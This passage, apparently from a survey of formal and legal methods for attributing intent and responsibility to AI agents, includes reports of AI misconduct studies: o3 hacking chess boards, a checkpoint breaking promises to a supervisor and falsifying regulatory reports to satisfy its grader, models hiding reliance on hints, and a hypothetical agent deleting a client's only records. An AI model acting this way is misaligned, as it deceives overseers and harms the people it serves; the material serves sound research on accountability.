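None of this shows what an agent was trying to achieve. To investigate this, Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare the agent's policy with other policies it could have followed. They borrow BDI logic's idea of an intention as a set of states the agent is committed to reaching. In 2011, Simari and Parsons mapped BDI intentions to policies in MDPs, so that an agent with a given intention follows a policy that maximises its chance of reaching the intended states. This mapping applies only to optimal policies.

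Trained policies are rarely optimal for any one outcome. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) gives three reasons: training may have stopped too early, the agent may have been balancing several goals, or its training environment may have differed from the real one. The method therefore measures how close a policy comes to the maximum.

For a state s, let Pmax and Pmin be the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the outcome under any policy in a chosen comparison set, and let Pπ be the probability under the agent's own policy. Then:

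- Scope of agency: σ(s) = Pmax − Pmin
- Intention quotient: ρ(s) = (Pπ − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

The scope of agency measures how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. The intention quotient is 1 if the agent's policy makes the outcome as likely as possible and 0 if the policy makes the outcome as unlikely as possible. For a sequence of states (a trace), the scope of agency is the average over the states. The intention quotient for a trace is an average weighted by the scope of agency, so states where the agent could make no difference do not count.

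Cano Córdoba and colleagues find evidence of intentional behaviour if the quotient is at least 0.75 and evidence of non-intentional behaviour if it is at most 0.25. In either case, the scope of agency must be at least 0.5. Cano Córdoba describes these thresholds as arbitrary but reasonable, and suggests adjusting them to the standard of proof, since a criminal conviction requires stronger evidence than a civil claim.

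### A car, a pedestrian and a parked truck

The method was tested on a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. The MDP has about 120,000 states, which record the positions of the car and the pedestrian, the car's speed and the conditions. The comparison set excludes policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because any normal driver would look dangerous compared with them.

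On the original trace, the car had an intention quotient of 0.73 but a scope of agency of only 0.18. It could have done little to avoid the collision, so the evidence was too weak for a verdict. The researchers then generated traces with the same movements but varied how slippery the road was and where, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck blocked the view. With 21 traces, including the original, the average scope of agency rose to 0.50 and the quotient to 0.84, which under this method is evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally.

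They then compared this car with two others in the same situation.

| Car's design | Traces used | Scope of agency | Intention quotient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Non-intentional |

The results match the designs described in Cano Córdoba's thesis. But the researchers wrote all three policies by hand, so the study shows only that the method can recover known differences in one scenario. It does not show how the method performs on trained policies, whose aims nobody knows in advance. Cano Córdoba adds that a fuller validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of what the cars intended.

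### Why deletion scores 1 whatever the aim

Suppose the data are lost with probability 0.9 if the disk agent deletes the folder and 0.1 if it archives the folder. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, well above the threshold. An agent that deletes the folder has an intention quotient of (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 1, the strongest possible evidence that it intended the loss. The quotient depends only on what the policy does, so it is the same whether the agent wants to destroy the records or only wants free space.

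This problem did not arise in the car study because a car that ignored the pedestrian drove differently from one that tried to hit the pedestrian. Cano Córdoba suggests on this basis that reckless or negligent policies will have quotients in the middle of the range. The disk example is an exception, because an agent that is indifferent to the data still scores 1 if the action that best serves its task is also the one most likely to destroy the data.

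Counterfactual traces can separate the two agents, but only if they change what the agent stands to gain. If an investigator adds equally many traces in which the disk already has plenty of space, the agent that wants space leaves the folder alone in half the cases and its quotient falls to 0.5, while the agent that wants to destroy the records still scores 1. This is close to the behavioural test of Ward and colleagues, which guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently. The car study varied the road, the view and the pedestrian's caution, but nothing that would have changed the car's reason for hitting someone.

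Cano Córdoba's thesis also defines commitment, inspired by Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. An agent is committed to an outcome along a trace if, from some point onwards, its quotient stays high whenever the outcome is still open, meaning neither almost certain nor almost impossible. This could help in the disk example, since only an agent that wants to destroy the data will go on to look for surviving copies. But as written, every agent meets the definition on any trace that ends with the outcome, because the starting point can be the last state. By then the outcome has occurred and is no longer open, so the condition holds automatically. The definition would need to fix an earlier starting point.

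The method also fails to account for what the agent believes. In Cano Córdoba's example, a car misreads speed limits of 30 as 80 and therefore speeds only in slow zones. The method finds evidence of intentional speeding, although the car is trying to obey the limit. Cano Córdoba accepts this result because, for other road users, the fault is systematic and has the same effect as deliberate speeding. That may justify recalling the car, but criminal law would treat the misreading differently from deliberate speeding.

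The scope-of-agency threshold can cause the opposite error. In the original disk example, if the backup program skips the folder with probability 0.1, the agent's scope of agency is only 0.1. A saboteur who deletes the folder hoping to destroy the data therefore gets no verdict, however clear the intention.

### Responsibility for a strategy

The same kind of checking can address responsibility for letting something happen. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) defines active and passive responsibility for strategies. A strategy specifies what the agent will do after each possible sequence of events. The paper describes outcomes in LTLf, a logic of time for finite sequences of events, with operators such as "next", "eventually" and "until".

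They add a stricter category, inexcusable passive responsibility. An agent has it if the outcome occurred and another strategy would have avoided it, and that strategy also avoids the outcome in every situation where the agent's own strategy does. In their example, a robot has to make sure that a plant gets water exactly once in a day. It waters the plant in the morning, and then it rains in the evening. The robot is passively responsible for the failure because doing nothing would have worked. But it has an excuse, because doing nothing would have failed if the day had stayed dry.

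In the original disk example, an agent that deletes the folder has no such excuse at (delete, skip). Archiving preserves the data whatever the backup program does, so it is at least as safe in every situation and safer in one. "Inexcusable" is a misleading word, because the comparison is based only on the loss, not on the benefit of freeing space. An agent that accepted a tiny risk for a large benefit would also be inexcusable by this definition.

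Before acting, an agent can use the same definitions to anticipate responsibility by checking whether a strategy could make it responsible in some possible outcome. De Giacomo and colleagues proved that a strategy can never lead to inexcusable passive responsibility exactly when no other strategy is better at avoiding the outcome in this sense. At least one such strategy always exists, so an agent can always avoid this form of responsibility.

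In 2023, Parker, Grandi and Lorini defined active and passive responsibility for plans, which are fixed sequences of actions. An observer attributing responsibility afterwards can read the environment's plan from a record of what happened. But if the environment reacts to the agent, the record does not show how it would have reacted had the agent acted differently. For example, if the backup program responds to the agent's commands, a log of Monday's deletion does not show what the program would have done if the agent had archived the folder. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore also define responsibility relative to a record. Under this definition, the agent is passively responsible if some way of filling in the environment's unseen reactions would make it so. This can attribute responsibility to an agent that could not in fact have prevented the outcome.

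The cost of checking depends on which part of the problem is large.

| Type of responsibility | Size of the outcome's formula | Size of the environment's description | Size of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, or passive | PSPACE-complete | 2-EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |
| Inexcusable passive | 2-EXPTIME-complete | 2-EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial |

PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory, while 2-EXPTIME problems can take doubly exponential time. So a long strategy is manageable, but a complicated description of how the environment may behave can make the check infeasible. Finding a strategy that avoids responsibility is also 2-EXPTIME-complete.

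Like an MDP, this framework has one agent and treats everything else as its environment. Mu and Najib use a probabilistic model with several agents. They divide responsibility among the agents, and they also compute stable combinations of strategies for agents that weigh their rewards against the responsibility they would incur. For outcomes that concern reaching or avoiding certain states, this also takes only polynomial memory. In *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023) start from a contract between two agents and work out which of them is to blame for a breach. In their example, two robots have to lift packages together, and a robot that fails to help gets a second chance before it breaks the contract. Checking time grows exponentially with the length of the contract.

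### What the checks need

All these methods need a model of the environment that is accurate in the relevant respects. In the original disk example, the agent's scope of agency equals the probability that the backup program skips the folder. Deletion counts as evidence of intent if that probability is 0.6 in the model, but there is no verdict if it is 0.4. A company that supplies the model of its own system could therefore decide the result by choosing one number. Cano Córdoba and colleagues hope that realistic simulators will make accurate models easier to obtain.

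The number of states also has to be small enough for exact calculation. If each folder on a disk can be in its original place, archived or deleted, ten folders give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. This is manageable, since the car study had about twice as many and its probability calculations generally took less than a second each. Twenty folders give about 3.5 billion states. Investigators can instead estimate probabilities by sampling runs, which takes less computation but is less precise.

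Finally, the investigator needs the policy in a form that shows which action the agent takes in each state, which a neural network does not provide. With 59,049 states, an investigator could run the network on every one and record its choices in a table, but this is impractical with billions. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested their programs partly on simplified MDPs that approximate neural policies. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose translating only the part of a network's behaviour that is relevant to the incident, but say that this would require a method that needs few samples. In both cases, the verdict applies to the translated policy, so an investigator has to show separately that the network would have acted the same way.

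## Whether trained models meet the conditions the logics assume

Even with a faithful translation of the policy, a verdict is reliable only if the logic's assumptions hold. STIT logic assumes that an agent has more than one available choice and a boundary separating it from other agents. The knowledge operator assumes that there is a fact about which situations the agent can tell apart, and the intention operator assumes that the agent aims at something. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether any of these assumptions hold for language models.

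### One output, one history

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampling procedure picks one. The procedure uses pseudo-random numbers, which depend entirely on a starting value called the seed. Apart from small rounding differences in the hardware, the same weights, input and seed always produce the same output.

Suppose a modeller includes all of this in the description of the moment when the disk agent acts, and the output is a deletion command. The agent then has a single choice cell, which contains every history through that moment. In variant A the loss is already settled, so the agent does not deliberatively see to it and could not have prevented it. None of the six responsibility formulas is true of the agent, whatever it knew or wanted.

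If the modeller leaves out the seed, the sampler picks "delete" on some histories and "archive" on others. STIT logic does not determine whether this draw belongs to the agent or to nature. The agent has two cells if the draw is its own, but if the draw is nature's, the agent has one cell containing both kinds of history and guarantees neither result. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that randomness makes an output variable without making the system its author. Operators can also switch sampling off, so that the model always picks the most probable token. If the agent's choice came from sampling, a company could free its agent from all responsibility by changing this setting.

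The philosopher Christian List gives a better argument for choice in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026). For List, the question is whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives and control its actions. A process can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another. A complete description of the disk agent's computer leaves only one possible next command. But the description "an agent that has been asked for space and can delete or archive" fits many combinations of prompt, seed and memory. Some lead to deletion and others to archiving, so both are possible at this level. STIT models of people work at the same level. They don't specify the state of every neuron in an administrator's brain, and if physics is deterministic, doing so would leave the administrator with only one choice cell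 too.

Leaving out detail is not enough, because it would give alternatives to almost anything. A script that deletes old files when a disk is 95 per cent full could either delete them or leave them if the description says only that "the disk is nearly full". List's explanatory condition has to exclude the script because the script's rule explains everything it does. Incompatibilists, who think determinism rules out free choice, will object that the extra histories reflect only what the modeller left out. But this objection applies equally to people if their brains are deterministic, so it gives no reason to treat software differently.

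Other critics accept that software can be autonomous but deny that autonomy is enough for responsibility. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that Martela ascribes "functional free will" to agents built on language models. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that List confuses functional autonomy with the free will that responsibility requires, which also involves consciousness and the ability to revise one's own values.

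### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet also argues without relying on determinism that moral responsibility requires an agent capable of commitment. Commitment in turn requires states that mean something to the agent itself and the capacity to regard an action as its own. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, whereas a person's thought that there is a dog in the yard means something to that person. Keshet likens language models to the thermometer because they learn statistical relations between tokens. On this view, models that reason step by step are no different, because they select among candidate answers by likelihood, consistency or an external score.

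But describing a model's mechanism does not settle whether it understands anything. A neuroscientist could describe an administrator's decision as cells firing according to electrochemical rules without showing that the administrator understood nothing. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete because it places sampling only after training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates outputs during training, and training reinforces those that score well. A disk agent also receives feedback from outside its text, because after it deletes a folder, the next directory listing no longer includes that folder. This gives the word "delete" some connection to events on the disk, though a much narrower one than a person's experience of losing documents.

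Keshet's point about ownership is harder to answer. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without reconciling the two or treating either as binding. If a commitment needs a holder that persists between conversations, whether an AI system can hold one depends on what we count as the agent.

Keshet's conclusion concerns only moral responsibility. Even if it is correct, [a]φ can be true of a language model, because the formula requires choice cells but not commitment.

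### Weights, a single run or a whole system

In "The agent deleted the folder", "the agent" could refer to the model's weights, the single run that issued the command, or the model together with its tools and memory. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) also focuses on the larger system, because a language model cannot form memories or carry out long-term plans by itself.

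The choice affects what the agent knew. Suppose a message says the folder has no backup, but it doesn't reach the run that deletes the folder. The table covers two ways this could happen and shows whether the agent received the message in each.

| What counts as the agent | Only another run of the model read the message | The harness received the message but cut it from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
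| The weights | Yes | No |
| The run that deleted the folder | No | No |
| The model with its harness and memory | Only if the runs share a memory | Yes |

Treating each run as an agent can also violate the independence of agents. Two runs with the same weights, input and seed always issue the same command, so there is no history on which one deletes and the other archives. A modeller must either count them as one agent or describe them without fixing their inputs. Treating the weights as the agent instead would make each team in the study by Srinivasan and colleagues a single agent, because each team ran on one model, and responsibility could not diffuse among its members.

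Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, doubt that a model has a single identity, because prompts can make it play many different roles. They compare it to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells us little about how the actor behaves off stage. This is a reason to treat the whole system as the agent, because a model playing a storage administrator in a harness with real permissions deletes real folders, whatever other roles the same weights could play.

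Enactivists, who think agency depends on the biological organisation of living things, would reject all three candidates. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) explains that they require an agent to set its own boundary, to have norms that come from the conditions of its own existence, and to regulate its interaction with its environment. Barandiaran and Almendros concluded on these grounds that current language models are not agents. This standard is stricter than the law's, which treats corporations as agents even though people set a corporation's boundaries.

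The model with its harness and memory is usually the best choice of agent when investigating an incident, because this system had the permissions and its records outlast the run. Experiments on a model's aims usually test the weights in new conditions, so their results apply to the incident only if the model would behave the same way in the original harness.

### When answers depend on wording

To apply the knowledge operator, an investigator has to specify which situations the model cannot tell apart. One proposal is to pick the situations in which it receives the same input. The model then counts as knowing everything that follows from its input, including the contents of a line about backups deep in a log, even if that line had no effect on its output.

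Another proposal is that a model cannot tell two situations apart if it behaves the same way in both. Because sampling makes behaviour vary, an investigator has to compare rates, and "about the same rate" is not transitive. Suppose a model deletes the folder in 50, 55 and 60 per cent of runs in three situations. A statistical test may find no difference between 50 and 55 or between 55 and 60, but detect one between 50 and 60. S5 knowledge requires a transitive relation, because without one an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it.

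A model's answers can also depend on how a question is worded. Suppose that after reading the same log, a model answers "no" to "Is there a backup?" but "yes" to "Has anyone backed this up?" If the two questions have the same correct answer in every possible world, K cannot hold for one wording and fail for the other in the same situation. A modeller can avoid the contradiction by treating the prompt as part of the situation, so that the model knows there is no backup when given one prompt but not the other. The relevant prompt is the one the agent had when it made the deletion. Its answers to an investigator's later questions are only indirect evidence of what it knew then.

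### Behaviour, activations and reasoning as evidence of knowledge

An investigator can rerun the agent after replacing "no backup configured" with "backup completed". If the agent deletes the folder more often when the message reports a backup, the message affects what it does. If the rate is the same, the agent may have ignored the message, or it may have understood it and not cared. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note, many philosophers who define beliefs by dispositions to act think they cannot specify those dispositions without referring to desires. The investigator could add an instruction to delete only folders that have a backup. If the agent obeys, it can use the message, but this does not show that it did so in the original run.

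Asking a model to classify situations gives weaker evidence of what it knows when it acts. In one study, language models could tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use, and the researchers concluded that models often know when they are being evaluated. Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting transcripts is different from recognising one's own situation. An image classifier can distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. A model that can tell from a log whether a folder has a backup may not have considered whether there was a backup when it deleted a folder itself.

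A model's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while processing an input, can reveal information that does not appear in its output. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence about whether models represent their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. An activation monitor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Researchers also altered Claude Fable 5's activations to suppress its representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using the information.

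A similar monitor for "no other copy exists" could detect knowledge in a disk agent that understood the danger and did not care. But the monitor might respond only to the word "backup". Altering the activations to test this would not change an indifferent agent's decision to delete, so investigators would have to look for an effect elsewhere, such as in the agent's answers to questions about the folder.

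Models' own accounts of their reasoning are often incomplete. Summerfield and colleagues describe a study in which models frequently changed their answers after receiving a hint but acknowledged relying on it in only 20 to 30 per cent of cases. Nobody had established how often to expect such omissions by chance, so they do not show that the models were trying to hide anything. If a disk agent writes "there is no backup, but I will delete the folder anyway", that is good evidence that it knew there was no backup, but failing to mention backups would be poor evidence that it did not know.

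*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, tries to separate knowing from unknowing failures. The researchers used a language model to classify more than 3,600 records of failed runs. Some descriptions in their scheme apply to an agent that does not recognise a deviation, and another applies to an agent that knows its output is bad but submits it anyway. The classifications were highly consistent across repeated runs (κ = 0.928, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers checked random samples by hand. But consistent classifications can still be wrong, and a person checking a record may also be unable to tell what the agent knew.

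### Beliefs and desires in language agents

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the best case for ascribing aims to language agents. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each agent in the town has a written backstory and a file of memories, and a language model uses the important memories to plan the agent's next day. One agent's backstory included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. That agent met all the others, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

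On one widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The party planner meets this condition. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so makes good sense of its behaviour. The planner meets this condition too, because without the goal of a party its conversations would have little in common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that few theories of belief or desire require consciousness. On one that does, an unconscious agent could be at most a borderline believer, and on another, which defines desire by a disposition to feel pleasure, it could have no desires.

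Summerfield and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to ascribe intentional states based on behaviour, but argue that many studies of AI misconduct do so without enough evidence. They compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were impressed by anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between his chimpanzee Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs.

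Research on AI has had similar problems. In a study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. In another study, a model failed to tell auditors about a request to write positive comments about its company's research. The researchers called this spontaneous deception, although the model may not have considered the request unethical.

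These two positions are compatible, because Dennett ascribes beliefs and desires only where they explain a system's behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or artefact would. A study without controls cannot show that they do, because it has not excluded simpler explanations. If someone claims that the disk agent deleted a folder to hide incriminating records, the obvious control is a folder of the same size with harmless contents.

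Summerfield and colleagues also complain that some experiments give a model a goal and then treat its pursuit of that goal as scheming, when the model may only be following instructions. This matters for whether the model developed an aim of its own, but less for the intention operator, which does not depend on where an aim came from. A person hired to destroy records intends to destroy them, and an agent given the same goal in its prompt may intend to as well.

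### Intent without planning

The Smallville agents write plans, but an agent trained by model-free reinforcement learning only looks up an action for the current state. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* compares this with human habits, which philosophers of action often count as intentional although they involve no deliberation. The paper also discusses Duff's test of failure, under which an agent intends the effects whose absence would make it regard its action as a failure.

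Many of these agents have a value function, which estimates the reward they can expect from a given state. The paper suggests using it to test for something like disappointment. For a disk agent in variant B, the estimate might fall if deletion failed to free any space but stay the same if a duplicate of the data was found. By this test, the agent would have intended to free space but not to lose the data.

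The test can give the wrong answer if it uses the training reward instead of what the agent learned. For example, the CoinRun agent's reward would suggest that it intended to collect coins, but its behaviour did not support this. The paper concludes that we may be able to call a model-free agent intentional only when we consider it together with its training environment. Investigators would then need access to that environment, which the developer usually controls.

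### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that wants to help its users and one that wants a high score behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues, who also describe their study in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by giving models false beliefs that put the grader and its rivals in conflict. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards some feature f, while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The difference between the copies is the grader gap:

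Grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers ¬f)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each authority prefers, so the model cannot simply imitate other models that obey the grader. The authorities' preferences must conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users wanted the same thing. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. This was one of the difficulties with the GPT-4 tests of intention.

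They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of o3 without safety training. For neutral matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training across 14 evaluations. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

The researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise when the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's.

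| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before the extra training, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87 per cent of the time. Its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

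To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks, but on three other evaluations, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also supplied models it had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one feature of coding style, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

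The study is strong evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty in these tests depended on what it believed the grader wanted. It does not show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. These differences matter little for deciding whether the model intended to break its promise, because direct intent covers means as well as ends. They matter more for predicting what the model will do when no grader is present.

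The results come from one training run, cover mostly short tasks, and describe altered copies of the model. A small gap would be hard to interpret because the model might have failed to recall the documents. Even if investigators found a large gap for the disk agent's model, they would still need evidence that the agent had the grader in mind when it deleted the folder.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

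Repeating a task many times can show whether a failure is systematic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, the part due to its average behaviour, and variance, the part due to differences between attempts:

Error = bias² + variance

They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". If the disk agent loses the data in a proportion p of runs and the target is to keep them, the squared-error version gives a bias² of p² and a variance of p(1 − p). The total error is p, so error-incoherence is 1 − p. It is 0.1 for an agent that loses the data in 90 per cent of runs and 0.9 for one that loses them in 10 per cent.

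Hägele and colleagues usually took at least 30 samples per question from models released in 2025, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions, including when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, they believe the objectives in their tasks were well specified, and they expect bias to matter more where developers reward the wrong thing.

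The division between bias and variance does not match the division between intended and accidental harm. An agent that always misreads the backup settings loses the data every time, so its error-incoherence is 0 although it never intends the loss. A saboteur that destroys records in one run in ten to avoid detection has an error-incoherence of 0.9. But repeated runs provide the baseline that Summerfield and colleagues found missing from many studies. If an agent destroys the only copy of a folder in 3 per cent of runs when the contents are harmless and in 40 per cent when they record its own mistakes, random error does not explain the difference.

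## From a formal verdict to someone who answers for the harm

Suppose an investigator establishes that the disk agent in variant A knowingly destroyed a client's records and could have archived them instead. The client still has nobody to claim against. Current law treats an AI system as property, which has no duties and cannot be a defendant, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency*.

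To get from K[a]φ to a person or company that answers for the harm, the investigator needs facts about the developer that built and trained the agent, the deployer that installed it and let it delete folders, and the user who asked it to free up space. Without those facts, blame can fall on whoever was closest to the harm. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

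### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody responsible for what the machines do. People normally answer for a machine because they control it and can predict its behaviour. But when a machine keeps learning, Matthias wrote, its manufacturer or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour". In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener describes the worry as being that two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge, are not met.

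This differs from the formal gaps in group decisions, where no single agent could have prevented the outcome. In variant A the agent could have prevented the loss, but nobody can sensibly punish the agent. The developer never saw this disk, and the manager asked only for space. After both had made their choices, the agent could still have archived the folder, so by the STIT definition neither the developer nor the manager saw to the loss.

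Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think existing law can close most of the gap. Criminal law does not always require a person to have intended the precise harm. Recklessness can be enough, so a court can examine the decision to release the system instead of the moment of deletion. In civil law, someone who gives an agent a broad mandate usually bears the risk of how the agent uses it. Employers have never had a complete defence merely because a human employee acted unexpectedly.

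Their reply weakens Matthias's premise. A developer who cannot predict which folder an agent will delete may still know that an agent with permission to delete will sometimes destroy the only copy of a file. But the reply does not cover kinds of failure that nobody had reason to expect. Gervais and Nay therefore expect courts to apply negligence where a risk is not yet documented and recklessness where it is. Refusing to test a system can also count against a developer, because the law can treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as having it.

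A gap can also arise when nobody can find the responsible person. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that non-human legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position. Rajagopalan concludes that this is an enforcement problem, which making the agent a legal person would not solve.

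### Too many people who must answer

Kiener holds that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against harms of that kind, even if they were not at fault. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in it.

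Contributing to a harm counts as causing it in this sense. In Kiener's example, a self-driving car crashes because its software speeds up during a brief gap in the fog and its owner has fitted tyres with poor grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so both the engineer and the owner must answer for it. The loss at (delete, skip) has the same structure, so the people behind the agent and the people behind the backup program are answerable, provided they had a duty to protect the data.

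Kiener excludes anyone whose contribution never took effect. If the disk fails at eleven, before the deletion scheduled for midnight, the agent's developer does not have to answer for the loss. Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation gives the same result.

Kiener's claim that responsibility is abundant does not refute Matthias, however, because Kiener defines responsibility as answerability, not blameworthiness. A developer who took every reasonable precaution may owe the client an explanation without deserving any blame. Many people may therefore have to answer for a loss even if nobody is to blame for it.

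Kiener's account also doesn't settle whom the client should approach first. He suggests that a larger causal contribution brings a stronger obligation to answer, but the size of a contribution depends on the theory of causation. If causing something means transferring energy to it, people whose acts were sufficient only together contribute less than people whose acts were each sufficient alone. If it means making a difference, the first group contributes more, because the harm would not have occurred without each of their acts.

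### Judging people by what was reasonable

Lawyers have proposed several ways of getting from the agent to these people, and they use intent differently. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the claim that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by replacing an employee with a program. They propose two remedies:

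- The law should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- Where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a person, it should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

Under the presumption, a court does not have to search a network's weights for intentions, but it also cannot distinguish between the two administrators in variant A. As in Ramírez Abarca's logic, an agent that deletes the folder to free space is treated as intending the loss just as much as one that wants to destroy evidence.

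The standard of reasonableness matters more for liability. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. Their proposal can even raise the duty. Suppose a law punishes only the deliberate destruction of evidence. A company that failed to take reasonable care would then be liable if its AI agent carelessly deleted evidence, but not if an employee did. Ayres and Balkin defend this difference by arguing that the law looks at people's actual states of mind partly to protect their liberty, and programs have no liberty to protect. But the extra liability falls on the people who use the programs, and they do have liberty to protect.

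A subjective ought helps in judging negligence. The American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In variant B, let p be the probability that the folder is the only copy. Always archiving the folder gives up 1 unit of value when a duplicate exists, so its expected burden is 1 − p, and it avoids an expected loss of 10p. The burden is smaller than the loss when p is above 1/11, which is also the threshold for the ought based on expected utility. Searching for a duplicate has a burden of 0.1, so omitting the search is negligent when p is above 0.01.

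The calculation has to use the probability that a reasonable developer or deployer would have assigned, not the agent's own estimate, and cover the precautions available to each company. Ayres and Balkin describe a chain in which one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third offers it to the public, with each company's duties depending on its role. For defamatory output, they list careful choice of training data, testing, filters, updates and warnings, and add that a warning does not excuse poor design. For the disk agent, the developer might have to test it on folders that have no backup, while the deployer might have to check that the backup service is running.

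### The agent's goal as evidence about its makers

Mukherjee and Chang use an agent's apparent intentions as evidence of what its makers intended. They call their approach a "permeable legal fiction", because a court looks through the system to the people who shaped it. The court examines three features:

- The system's goal-directedness is evidence of its makers' intent.
- Its ability to predict outcomes is evidence of what they could foresee.
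- Its safety design is evidence of how much care they took.

Evidence of a goal can include a reward function, an objective written into the code, or the examples used for fine-tuning. A reward for getting around copyright protection would point to a specific intent to infringe. A reward for maximising engagement whatever the consequences, which foreseeably leads to harmful content, would point to recklessness or negligence. A second tool is a causal graph of people, companies and AI systems, used to divide the fault among them.

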